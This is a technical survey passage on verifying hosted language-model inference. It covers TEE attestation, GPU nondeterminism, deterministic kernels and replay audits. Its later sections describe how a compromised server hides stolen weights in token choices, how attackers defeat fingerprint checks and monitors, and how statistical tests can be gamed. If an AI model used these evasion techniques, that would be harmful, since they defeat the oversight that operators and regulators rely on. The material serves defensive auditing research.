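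In Sakurai's solution, the owner signs a certificate for each of its processors that includes the processor's unique identifier. The verifier compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds. A report signed with a key stolen from another machine would carry that machine's identifier and fail the comparison. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD can issue special signing keys to registered cloud providers.

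Knowing the owner may also help when an attacker diverts a client to a compromised machine after the client has verified a legitimate one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden that tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection it helps secure. None prevented this attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

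An owner's certificate can be trusted only as far as the owner can. Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's machines, so the scheme does not protect against an organisation that attacks its own hardware. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of blockchain projects, instead sends human witnesses to confirm which provider controls a given processor. This is closer to what a regulator needs, but visiting each machine in a large GPU cluster would be slow, and the witnesses would miss any board installed after their visit.

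### Who runs the verifier?

Many customers use a service that checks the evidence and returns a signed token, instead of checking the evidence themselves. The cloud provider may run this service, as Microsoft does on Azure, or the chip maker may, as NVIDIA does for GPUs. The customer then trusts the service to check the evidence properly. Spina and colleagues want each piece of evidence to carry a label showing which of these routes it took, so that a customer can reject tokens from a provider it does not trust.

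Customers who run their own verifier still need reference values, which usually come from the vendor. On Azure, the TDX launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software that runs inside the confidential virtual machine and measures the customer's operating system. Microsoft has published this layer's source code, but customers can't rebuild it and confirm that the hash matches. Google signs its firmware measurements but doesn't publish the firmware's source code. In both cases, customers can verify that the cloud company approved the software, but not what the software does. NVIDIA's lists of reference values for the GPU have the same limitation.

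In C8s, Asad and colleagues run the verifier itself in a TEE, so a customer can check the verifier's code before relying on its decisions. The customer then needs a trustworthy measurement of the verifier, and an attack on the TEE could affect both the verifier's machine and the machine it checks.

A public transparency log accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove or rewrite old ones without detection. A developer adds the hash of every release, and the customer's software refuses to connect to a server whose measurement is missing from the log. The developer could still publish a malicious release, but could not secretly give it to one customer. WhatsApp's third-party record of approved measurements works on this principle. This protection depends on everyone seeing the same log, so independent observers have to compare copies.

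Spina and colleagues also log verdicts. In their design, one component checks the evidence and another, the publisher, sends the verdicts to customers. If the publisher hid a failure, the failure would still appear in the log, provided the publisher cannot control what goes into it. A compromised checker could also defeat this safeguard by sending the same false verdict to the publisher and the log.

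### What a trace gives away

A log of kernel launches would reveal a good deal about a secret model. A reader could roughly infer the number of layers from the number of launches per token, and the layers' width from the launch settings. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies that reconstructed models from traffic on memory and GPU connections. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, but publishing a detailed trace would reveal some of the same information.

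Customers would lose privacy too. Longer prompts usually need more thread blocks, and an attention kernel's loop counts would reveal roughly how long each conversation was. The text itself may affect which branches the server takes, for instance in a filter for banned words.

Expert routing could reveal more. Each layer of Qwen3-235B has 1.4 trillion possible combinations of experts for a token, so the choice could carry up to 40 bits of information, while identifying a token in a vocabulary of 150,000 takes only about 17. The real figure is lower because routers do not use all combinations equally. Still, someone who could run the same model might recover many of a customer's words from the routing in several layers. Batching offers some protection if the trace shows only how many tokens went to each expert, not whose they were.

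A malicious host may learn some of this without leaving evidence. AMD's *TDXRay* summarises research on a tool that lets a host track which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses. AMD considers the techniques already known and outside the scope of what SEV-SNP protects against. *SKYFALL* goes further and recovers data from confidential virtual machines on AMD processors.

Releasing only a checker's verdict, as in MITRE's draft, keeps the trace private, but outsiders have to trust the checker. As a compromise, an operator could keep the records encrypted, publish their hash immediately, and open selected ones to an auditor later. In the earlier example, the full trace would fill about 690 terabytes per GPU per day, which is impractical to keep for long, while the launch log would need only 138 gigabytes.

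### What each verifier can assume

The same evidence may satisfy one verifier and be nearly useless to another:

| Assumption | Operator looking for exploited bugs | Customer who distrusts the host | Regulator who distrusts the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suspect cannot alter the recorder | Reasonable if the recorder runs outside the application | Reasonable if the recorder is in the measured image and the TEE holds | Also requires that the operator cannot reconfigure it |
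| Nobody has tampered with the hardware | The operator guards its own machines or chose who does | Requires trust in the data centre's owner | The suspect may control the building |
| The verifier and reference values are sound | The operator can supply both | Requires values from a source other than the host, ideally in a public log | Requires an independent verifier and software that outsiders can rebuild |
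| Somebody reliable examines the trace | The operator can do it, within its privacy rules | A verdict may be enough if the customer trusts the checker | Requires access to the records or to the checker's code |

An operator looking for bugs wants the evidence to be true. It can trust the driver, its own reference values and a checker it wrote itself, because an attacker who enters through a malformed prompt controls none of them at first. The remaining danger is that the attacker later takes over the operating system. A recorder with more privilege than the operating system helps protect the evidence if that happens.

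A dishonest operator may control all four. It could buy the equipment for the *TEE.fail* attack for far less than the price of one datacentre GPU, use it on a machine in its own building, and sign whatever trace the regulator expects. More detailed traces would not help, because the operator could forge them as easily as short ones. The regulator would need somebody else to guard the machines, or a way to check the results on hardware that the operator does not control.

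*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests running the same workload with several operators, since one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. This makes secrets harder to keep, because every operator that holds them could leak them. It also requires honest machines to produce matching results.

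## Why do honest runs give different results, and can that be prevented?

By default, honest runs often give different results. Two servers can run the same model on the same prompt, always choose the highest-scoring token, and still return different text, so a verifier that compares hashes cannot distinguish these honest differences from fraud.

The disagreement starts with rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so near 100,000,000 it can represent only every eighth whole number. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and the order of the operations matters:

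(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single value, and the GPU orders the additions for speed. Suppose it has to add 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose exact sum is 2. If one multiprocessor adds them from left to right, rounding drops the first 1 and the total is 1. If two multiprocessors add a pair each and then combine their results, rounding drops both 1s and the total is 0.

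### From a rounding error to a different answer

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token a model picks when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose the next token could be "Queens", with a score (or logit) of 21.25, or "New", with 21.125. Adding in a different order could push both sums across a rounding boundary and swap the scores. The model would then write "New", and that word would become part of the input for every later step.

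In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab reported asking a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the sampler always chose the most likely token. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". By the 1,000th token there were 80 different answers.

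In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before first differing, and a second difference usually followed almost immediately.

Most of these differences do not change the substance of the output. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a smaller Qwen3 model at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, and overall accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points. A verifier comparing hashes of the text would have raised a false alarm on 60% of the problems. The effect can be worse for models that reason at length. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small early differences can lead such a model to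 a different chain of thought and affect its accuracy.

### What changes the order

GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which can change the result of atomic additions, where many threads add to one shared total as they finish. This is a common explanation for why honest runs differ, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model usually needs no atomic additions to produce a token. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same bits every time. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces run-to-run differences in some integer-quantised models to atomic additions.

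The more common cause is variation in other customers' requests. A server given exactly the same set of requests would return the same answers, but no customer controls who else is using it. The number of requests in a batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums. If there is only one request, the GPU may split a long sum across several multiprocessors to keep them busy, whereas it can give each multiprocessor whole sums if there are many.

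Some sources of variation change only the numbers, while others also change which kernels run or which branches they take:

| Source | Why the numbers change | Effect on kernels and branches |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Other requests change the size of the arrays | Often different kernels or launch settings |
| Reduction strategy | The GPU splits a sum into more or fewer parts | Different loop counts, sometimes an extra step to combine the parts |
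| Atomic operations | Threads add to a total in the order they finish | None directly |
| Kernel selection | Two kernels for one operation may add in different orders | A different kernel hash |
| GPU model | Each generation has its own machine code and preferred kernels | Different kernel hashes |
| Parallel layout | More GPUs produce more partial sums to combine | Different array sizes and communication steps |
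| Expert routing | A tiny change in a router's scores can select another expert | Different array sizes, and possibly different launches |
| Random seed | The sampler draws a different token | Later steps may differ, and the answer may end sooner |

How the server processes a conversation also affects the results. In an example from Xin and colleagues, a server either processes 150 tokens all at once or processes a 100-token prompt and then generates the other 50 tokens one by one. The terms in the attention sums are grouped differently in the two cases, so the results can differ even though the text is the same.

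### Matching numbers and matching paths

Runs can produce identical numbers even when they execute differently. On the smaller Qwen3 model, Xin and colleagues found 18 kernel configurations for the expert layers that all gave the same bits as the one in SGLang's deterministic mode. On another model, two versions of an attention kernel that differed only in tile width disagreed on 31 of 32 token probabilities. Nothing in the source code showed which differences would change the output, so the researchers had to find out by measurement.

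Input-output attestation requires only the output numbers, or just the output text, to match. Control-flow attestation also has to allow for differences in execution path between honest runs, including the kernel changes that batching causes.

In most arithmetic kernels, array sizes set the loop counts, so a rounding error doesn't change the execution path. It can change the path where the program branches on a computed value, as when a router picks an expert or the engine checks whether the model has produced an end marker.

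### Fixing the order of addition

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three kinds of language-model operation that involve long sums.

For normalisation, each multiprocessor handles whole rows, even when a small batch leaves some idle. Matrix multiplication uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library.

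Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because a long conversation can make one request's sum very long, and computing it on a single multiprocessor would be slow. The usual method splits the sum into more or fewer parts depending on how busy the GPU is, so it might cut 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250 one time and two of 500 the next. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead. With a size of 256, it always cuts those tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant versions of all three kinds of kernel, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

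SGLang and vLLM soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that SGLang's scheduler also had to change. If a server that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time receives two 6,000-token prompts, it normally takes all of the first and 2,192 tokens of the second. If attention works in parts of 2,048 tokens, this cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second part, and the position of the cut depends on the first prompt's length. In deterministic mode, the scheduler cuts prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens.

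SGLang also derives its random numbers from a seed, so the same request can give exactly the same answer even when the temperature is above zero. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers changed when another request in the batch always took the top token or used a different sampling rule.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta feature, although the list of tested models now includes DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On some NVIDIA GPUs, this mode changes the tile sizes of matrix multiplications with the size of the batch while keeping the results the same. An operator could therefore turn it on, get identical answers every time, and still produce different launch logs.

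### Checking tokens after generating them

LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the ordinary fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. It relies on most kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever their input has the same shape.

Suppose the server has settled on one token, A. The fast path generates three more, B, C and D, in a batch with other customers' requests. The server then runs the model again on A, B, C and D together, in a checking pass that always has the same shape. This pass predicts the token after each of the four. If it also predicts B, C and D, the server releases them along with the prediction that follows D. If it predicts B and then X, the server releases B and X, discards C and D, and resumes from X. The server also replaces the fast path's stored attention data for these tokens with data from the checking pass, because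 small errors in the fast path's data could affect later tokens. Every pass settles at least one new token.

In practice, each checking pass covers many tokens. Gond and colleagues found that checking 256 tokens of one request at a time made the server recompute 46% of tokens, compared with 7% when it checked 32 at a time. Small checks use the GPU poorly, so LLM-42 groups them, for example by checking 32 tokens from each of eight requests together.

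LLM-42's main advantage is that it does extra work only for requests that need a repeatable answer. In a test with 11 requests, one of them deterministic, it generated 911 tokens per second, against 931 for ordinary serving and 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode. A service that issued a checkable receipt for every answer would lose this advantage. In *CoRun*'s tests, LLM-42 was slower than batch-invariant kernels when every request had to be deterministic. It discarded 24% of its fast-path tokens on a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and 45% on a mixture-of-experts model of similar size, possibly because rounding errors sometimes changed the choice of expert.

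LLM-42 would also complicate a launch log. Whether the fast path makes a mistake depends on the other requests, so two honest runs could give the same answer after different numbers of checks and restarts.

### Padding every batch to the same size

CoRun, from Nanjing University, Tencent and Peking University, prevents the shape from changing. It processes each prompt alone. During decoding, it fills empty places in the batch with dummy tokens to keep the batch size fixed, at 256 in the published tests. Most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch if the batch size is fixed. CoRun replaces or restricts the exceptions, which are attention kernels that split their sums and one way of combining results across GPUs. Each request also keeps its own random-number state when it moves to another place in the batch.

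The developers ran 32 prompts on each of three large models, first alone and then in a batch of 32. All the tokens and their probabilities matched. The test covered at most eight tokens per prompt, but *CoRun* also gives a proof by induction: if the state is identical before a step, the fixed shape keeps it identical afterwards.

CoRun suits a busy server. Its throughput was 15–324% higher than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but with a single active request it was slower when the padded size exceeded 64. Prompts also have to wait for one another. In one test, the server spent the first 30 seconds processing prompts and generated no further tokens until it had finished.

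Unlike the other methods, padding makes every decoding step replay the same CUDA graph, so a verifier would need to approve only one recording for decoding. The attention kernels' loop counts would still vary with the length of each conversation.

### Fixing the choice of kernel

Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the code that selects among them depends on the batch. It analyses this code, finds the few values through which the batch affects the choice, and replaces them with constants. For attention on Llama-3.1-70B, three constants are enough.

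A tuning program takes about 10 to 20 minutes to pick the fastest constants for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes, those constants can become slow. In the worst test, constants tuned for short chats made a server take 4.17 times as long per token on long documents. Two sets of constants can also give different answers, so a receipt would have to record which set the server used.

*EigenAI* describes a stricter approach. Its developers built on llama.cpp, an open-source inference program, and wrote kernels that add numbers in a fixed tree order and never use atomic additions. They also fix the GPU type, driver and libraries. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, the hashes of the prompt, logits and tokens always matched, even with other work running on the GPUs. Faulty memory unexpectedly caused some variation in early tests, until the developers turned on error correction.

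### What determinism costs

The published measurements use different models, loads and baselines:

| Method | Measured by | Test | Compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B, one GPU, 1,000 requests | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025 | LMSYS | Qwen3-8B, one H200, 256 requests | 34% longer on average |
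| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026 | Xin and colleagues | Same models and GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per token |
| LLM-42, 2% of requests deterministic | Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100, 12 requests per second | 3% higher median latency |
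| LLM-42, all requests deterministic | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100, 12–18 requests per second | About 4–5 times the median latency |
| CoRun | *CoRun* | One decoding step for 32 requests, GPU model not stated | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | 1.04–1.17 times the latency per token |
| EigenAI | *EigenAI* | llama.cpp, H100, batch of 8, 1,024 tokens | 1.8% higher latency |

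The largest ratios for SGLang and vLLM partly reflect overloaded servers, where a slower engine's queue keeps growing. When Xin and colleagues ran each system at a load it could sustain, the deterministic modes still took 2.0–2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they highlighted. EigenAI's low figure comes from a small batch on a simpler engine, so it does not show that a busy vLLM server could be made deterministic with 1.8% overhead.

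Detent's result is the most encouraging for a commercial service, because it covers large models, several GPUs and every request. If other teams can reproduce it, cost will no longer be a strong reason to give up on identical answers within one fixed system.

### Across GPUs, vendors and versions

Getting identical results from different systems is much harder. In EigenAI's tests, none of the hashes from an A100 matched those from an H100. The logits differed by only about 10⁻⁷, so much of the text may have been the same, but any difference in the logits changes a hash that includes them.

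*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, which gave bit-identical results for the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). A whole answer is certain to match across GPUs only if attention and the remaining operations also give identical results.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode is meant to keep an answer from depending on the batch, but it does not guarantee that an AMD GPU will produce the same bits as an NVIDIA GPU. The mode was at first limited to NVIDIA's H- and B-series GPUs. It now also supports older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel, while Huawei's Ascend chips need a separate operator library.

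The number of GPUs the model is split across also matters. Two partial sums give the same total in either order, but with three or more, the grouping can change the rounding. Researchers have built kernels that use one fixed tree of additions for any number of GPUs. Xin and colleagues did not include these kernels in Detent, so its answers match only between servers that split the model in the same way.

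Some 8-bit formats scale all the numbers in an array by a common factor that depends on the largest of them. If the array holds a whole batch, one customer's prompt can change how the server rounds the numbers computed from another's, even if every sum runs in the same order. Xin and colleagues recommend using a separate factor for each token, or one fixed in advance.

Software updates can also change the output bits, so EigenAI's operators must use specific driver and CUDA versions. An auditor who wanted to reproduce a year-old answer would need the same type of GPU and the old software, perhaps including a driver with a security flaw that the operator had since fixed. The alternative is to accept small numerical differences, which makes some cheating harder to detect.

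## Can a model's answers be checked by running it again?

A verifier that has the model can run it again and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences. The verifier needs no record of which kernels the provider's machine launched or which execution paths they took. If a bit flip, a hijacked kernel or a cheaper model changed the answer, the second run can reveal the change.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic audit. The provider's gateway logs each request and answer, the model and code versions, and the sampler's random seed. An isolated, trusted machine replays a random selection of requests, and a security team investigates any large discrepancies. A sampler running above temperature zero chooses tokens at random, but knowing the seed nearly determines each choice, so the verifier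 doesn't have to accept many different answers.

A customer or regulator could run the same audit against a provider. Someone other than the provider should then choose the seed, so that the provider can't pick a favourable one.

### Why checking costs less than generating

To generate a 300-token answer, the GPU runs the model about 300 times and reads the weights from memory each time. A verifier already has the finished text, so it can process the prompt and all 300 tokens together. This single pass, known as prefill, gives the model's prediction at every position.

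*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a language model using answers generated on strangers' computers. It reports checking those answers up to 100 times faster than the computers produced them.

Prefill also stops one small difference from spreading. In the earlier example of Feynman's birthplace, a verifier that generated its own answer could diverge from the provider's text after the first different word. With prefill, the verifier predicts every later token from the provider's text in a single pass, so the disagreement counts only once.

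### DiFR

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", measures how far each token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. It relies on the way vLLM samples. The sampler adds a random number to each possible token's score, and the token with the highest total wins. The seed determines the random numbers, so the verifier can reproduce them exactly. For example, at a temperature of 1:

| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
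|---|---|---|---|
| Queens | 21.250 | 0.400 | 21.650 |
| New | 21.125 | 0.500 | 21.625 |
| Brooklyn | 18.000 | 0.200 | 18.200 |

The verifier would choose "Queens". If the provider returned "New", the gap is only 0.025, which rounding could explain. If it returned "Brooklyn", the gap is 3.45, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. In general, the token-level score for a returned token t is

δ(t) = maxᵢ(ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ),

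where ℓ is the model's score, g is the random number and T is the temperature. More than 98% of tokens normally match and score zero. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. Their honest runs covered different GPUs and ways of splitting the model, so the test would tolerate ordinary rounding differences. They then changed one setting at a time. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three to check. Each figure is the chance that a batch of tokens from the altered server scores higher than one from an honest server, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

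| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong random seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.978 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data rounded to 8 bits | 0.832 | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

The temperature change was hard to detect because honest A100 and H200 runs of this model already differed. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

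The team also simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the model's scores for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top two. Averaging hid this bug on the Qwen mixture-of-experts model, but a version of the test that counted only the largest gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens. Providers have reason to look for such bugs in their own services. Karvonen and colleagues cite one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and made its models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

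A simpler check ignores the seed and measures how likely the text is under the model, on average. But a provider serving a 4-bit model can adjust the temperature until this average looks right. On Llama-3.1-8B, this adjustment brought the simpler check close to chance, while DiFR still worked.

DiFR's activation-level score compares the model's activations, the thousands of intermediate values it computes for each token, instead of the tokens themselves. The provider multiplies each token's activations by a shared random matrix to produce a fingerprint of perhaps eight or 32 numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. On the Qwen mixture-of-experts model, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit attention data. The provider has to modify its server to produce these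 fingerprints, and they do not show whether the sampler chose the tokens correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues did not test constrained decoding, which forces an answer into a given format, or speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. This is a significant gap, because many providers use speculative decoding to save time. They sketch an extension for speculative decoding that would log how the server arrived at each token.

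At temperature zero, anyone with the weights can check a provider's answers without knowing its random seed. In November 2025, the team tested five public services running Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three were further away, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by behaving well at temperature zero and cheating on all other requests.

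### Fingerprints and attempts to fool them

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier fingerprint, which *INTELLECT-2* used. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, along with their positions, because rounding affects large values less than small ones. The provider then finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends its coefficients, which take 258 bytes. The verifier runs the model over the text, evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own 128 largest values and compares the results with those values.

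One part of the comparison counts how many values have a different floating-point exponent. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention software differed in at most 28 of the 128 values, while runs with a secretly altered system prompt differed in at least 67. Ong and colleagues set the limit at 38 differences. Their test also caught every substituted model, but the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic was small. Karvonen and colleagues found that their own fingerprints needed 25–75% less data for the same accuracy.

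A provider can pass either kind of fingerprint check by having a small model write the answer, then running the large model once over the finished text and sending the resulting genuine fingerprint. The provider still has to own and run the large model, but avoids the slow work of generating text with it. DiFR's token-level score can detect the substitution because the small model's tokens will often differ from those the large model would have produced with the same seed.

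In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) attacked TOPLOC by adding noise to early layers and swapping words in prompts, and its detection rate fell to about 83%. In their own method, the provider first sends a commitment, a short value that fixes the intermediate results from every layer without revealing them. The verifier then chooses which layers to inspect and recalculates selected entries. The method detected 96% of the attacks, checking needed no GPU, and the overhead was about 1% on a ten-second run of Llama-2-13B. An error in an unchecked entry would go undetected, so the verifier has to make some of its choices at random.

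*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes another commitment, based on features that a separate network extracts from the model's activations. The commitment takes 224 bytes per request and adds at most 2.1% to the running time in batches of 32, but 18.5% for a single request.

Tests that measure only the style and statistics of the text, such as *Model Equality Testing*, are easier to defeat, because imitating a model's general style is much easier than predicting the exact token it would choose with a given seed. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes GhostPrint, an attack that fine-tunes a cheap model to imitate whatever features the test measures.

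### How many answers to audit

Suppose a provider alters a fraction f of its answers, and one audit detects an altered answer with probability p. The chance that n random audits catch at least one is

1 − (1 − fp)ⁿ.

If the provider alters 1% of answers and auditing an altered answer always reveals the change, 300 audits have about a 95% chance of catching at least one, as in the earlier example of sampled traces. If audits detect only half of the altered answers they check, the verifier needs about 600 for the same chance. These numbers are almost the same whether the service sends ten thousand answers a day or a billion.

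Random audits are much worse at finding rare, targeted changes. If the provider alters one answer in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 audits to have a 95% chance of detecting a change. If it alters only one customer's answer out of a million answers, 300 audits have a 0.03% chance of including it. A customer worried about one important answer is better off having that answer replayed.

The value of p depends on the prompt as well as the change. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to tests that use only the text. Its example is a provider that uses a 4-bit model for 10% of requests. The test detected the 4-bit model 42% of the time with a prompt that has many possible answers, so about 72 queries were enough. With a prompt that has few possible answers, the detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

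False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each audit of an honest answer has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, 300 audits have a 95% chance of raising at least one. Unless a single audit shows an enormous discrepancy, a verifier therefore has to combine evidence from many answers before accusing a provider.

As with sampled traces, the choice of what to check has to be unpredictable. In *INTELLECT-2*, contributors earned rewards for valid work and faced penalties for invalid work, and they could not predict which batches would be audited.

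### Forcing a re-run

Several systems assume an answer is correct unless somebody challenges it within a set time. The provider puts down a deposit, which it loses if a re-run proves the challenger right. In *EigenAI*, a committee repeats the computation inside TEEs, and the answer stands if at least two-thirds of the members get exactly the same bytes. The TEEs keep the customer's prompt private, but using them requires trusting the hardware, which replay otherwise avoids.

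*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that works across different GPUs. The provider and a challenger both run the model and check whether their results agree within tolerances measured in advance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. If they disagree, the provider splits the model's list of operations into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose results fall outside the tolerances. They repeat this with the chosen part until one operation remains, which takes 12 rounds for 4,000 operations if they halve the list each time. A referee then checks whether the provider's result for that operation is within the largest possible rounding error, or a committee repeats the operation and votes.

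In a dispute, the challenger had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as in one normal run. When the check used only the largest possible rounding error as its limit, attacks designed for that limit changed the output of Qwen3-8B in up to 2.4% of attempts. None succeeded against the measured tolerances. These tests used 32-bit arithmetic, so they do not show how well the tolerances would work at the lower precision that most language-model servers use.

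*Verde* (2025) describes a system that gives several providers the same job and resolves any disagreement by narrowing it to one operation. It uses kernels that produce identical bits on different hardware. Each job runs at least twice, which is a lot of computation for routine answers.

Yao and colleagues also calculate how large the penalty must be to deter cheating. If cheating saves a provider $1 per answer, supervision catches 5% of cheating, and there are no false accusations, the penalty must exceed $1 / 0.05 = $20. A challenger earns nothing by checking honest answers, so volunteers may stop checking once cheating becomes rare. *TAO* therefore adds random audits funded by customers' fees.

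### Limiting stolen data

Replay can also limit how much data a compromised server hides in its answers. Suppose the next word could equally well be "big" or "large". An attacker who controls the server can choose "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1, and an accomplice posing as a customer can read the bits. The text still looks normal. With enough answers, the attacker could send out the model's weights.

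A fixed seed removes most of the freedom to hide data in the choice of tokens. A token can carry no hidden data if the verifier would accept only that token at its position, and at most one bit if the verifier would accept two. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left more than one acceptable choice for only about 2% of tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculated that an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing data to carry hidden data, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Under that limit, stealing a one-terabyte model from a company that sends out 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

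In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried to turn this limit into an alarm that went off at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. The alarm flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers and missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed.

Their replacement combines evidence across answers. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each answer. Suppose 2% of honest answers contain a disagreement too large for rounding to explain easily. The monitor could multiply the value by 5.9 after such an answer and by 0.9 after any other. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5.9 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 1, so the value doesn't tend to grow. Three suspicious answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 205. The real monitor averages seven such values, each with a different cutoff for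 what counts as suspicious, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. However long it runs, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the traffic and software stay like those used to calibrate it.

On four models, this monitor caught the attacker without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two tokens are almost tied, so the changes look like ordinary rounding differences. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught such an attacker sending 0.026 bits per token, typically after 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had not caught one sending 0.030 bits per token after 250 answers.

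At that second rate, a one-terabyte model would take about three years to leak from a system that outputs 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, assuming four bytes per token. Replay is therefore a useful defence for large secrets. It is a poor defence for small ones, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

### What a second run can't check

The auditor needs to know exactly what the provider was supposed to run. The log has to include the same details as a receipt, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds to these the model's full configuration and the preprocessing of its input. If the model used a web search or another tool, the auditor also needs the results the model received, because the same search may return something different later.

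The main obstacle to rerunning a closed model is getting the weights. The developer can replay its own traffic, but customers can't, and the developer may refuse to give a regulator a copy of the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a check that keeps the weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of its model and sends each customer a commitment to the scores behind the answer. An auditor poses as a customer, reveals its identity after receiving the answer, and demands a cryptographic proof for that request. The provider has to store only about a kilobyte per token.

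Random audits of real traffic also expose customers' prompts to the auditor, unless the replay runs inside a TEE. A customer can consent to an audit of their own conversation, but a regulator checking whether other people received altered answers would need access to those people's conversations.

Missing log entries are as much a problem here as missing receipts. Rinberg and colleagues assume an append-only log, a gateway that blocks any output without a matching request, and an attacker with no other way to send data out. But a compromised server might encode bits in the delays between tokens, which a replay of the text would not reveal.

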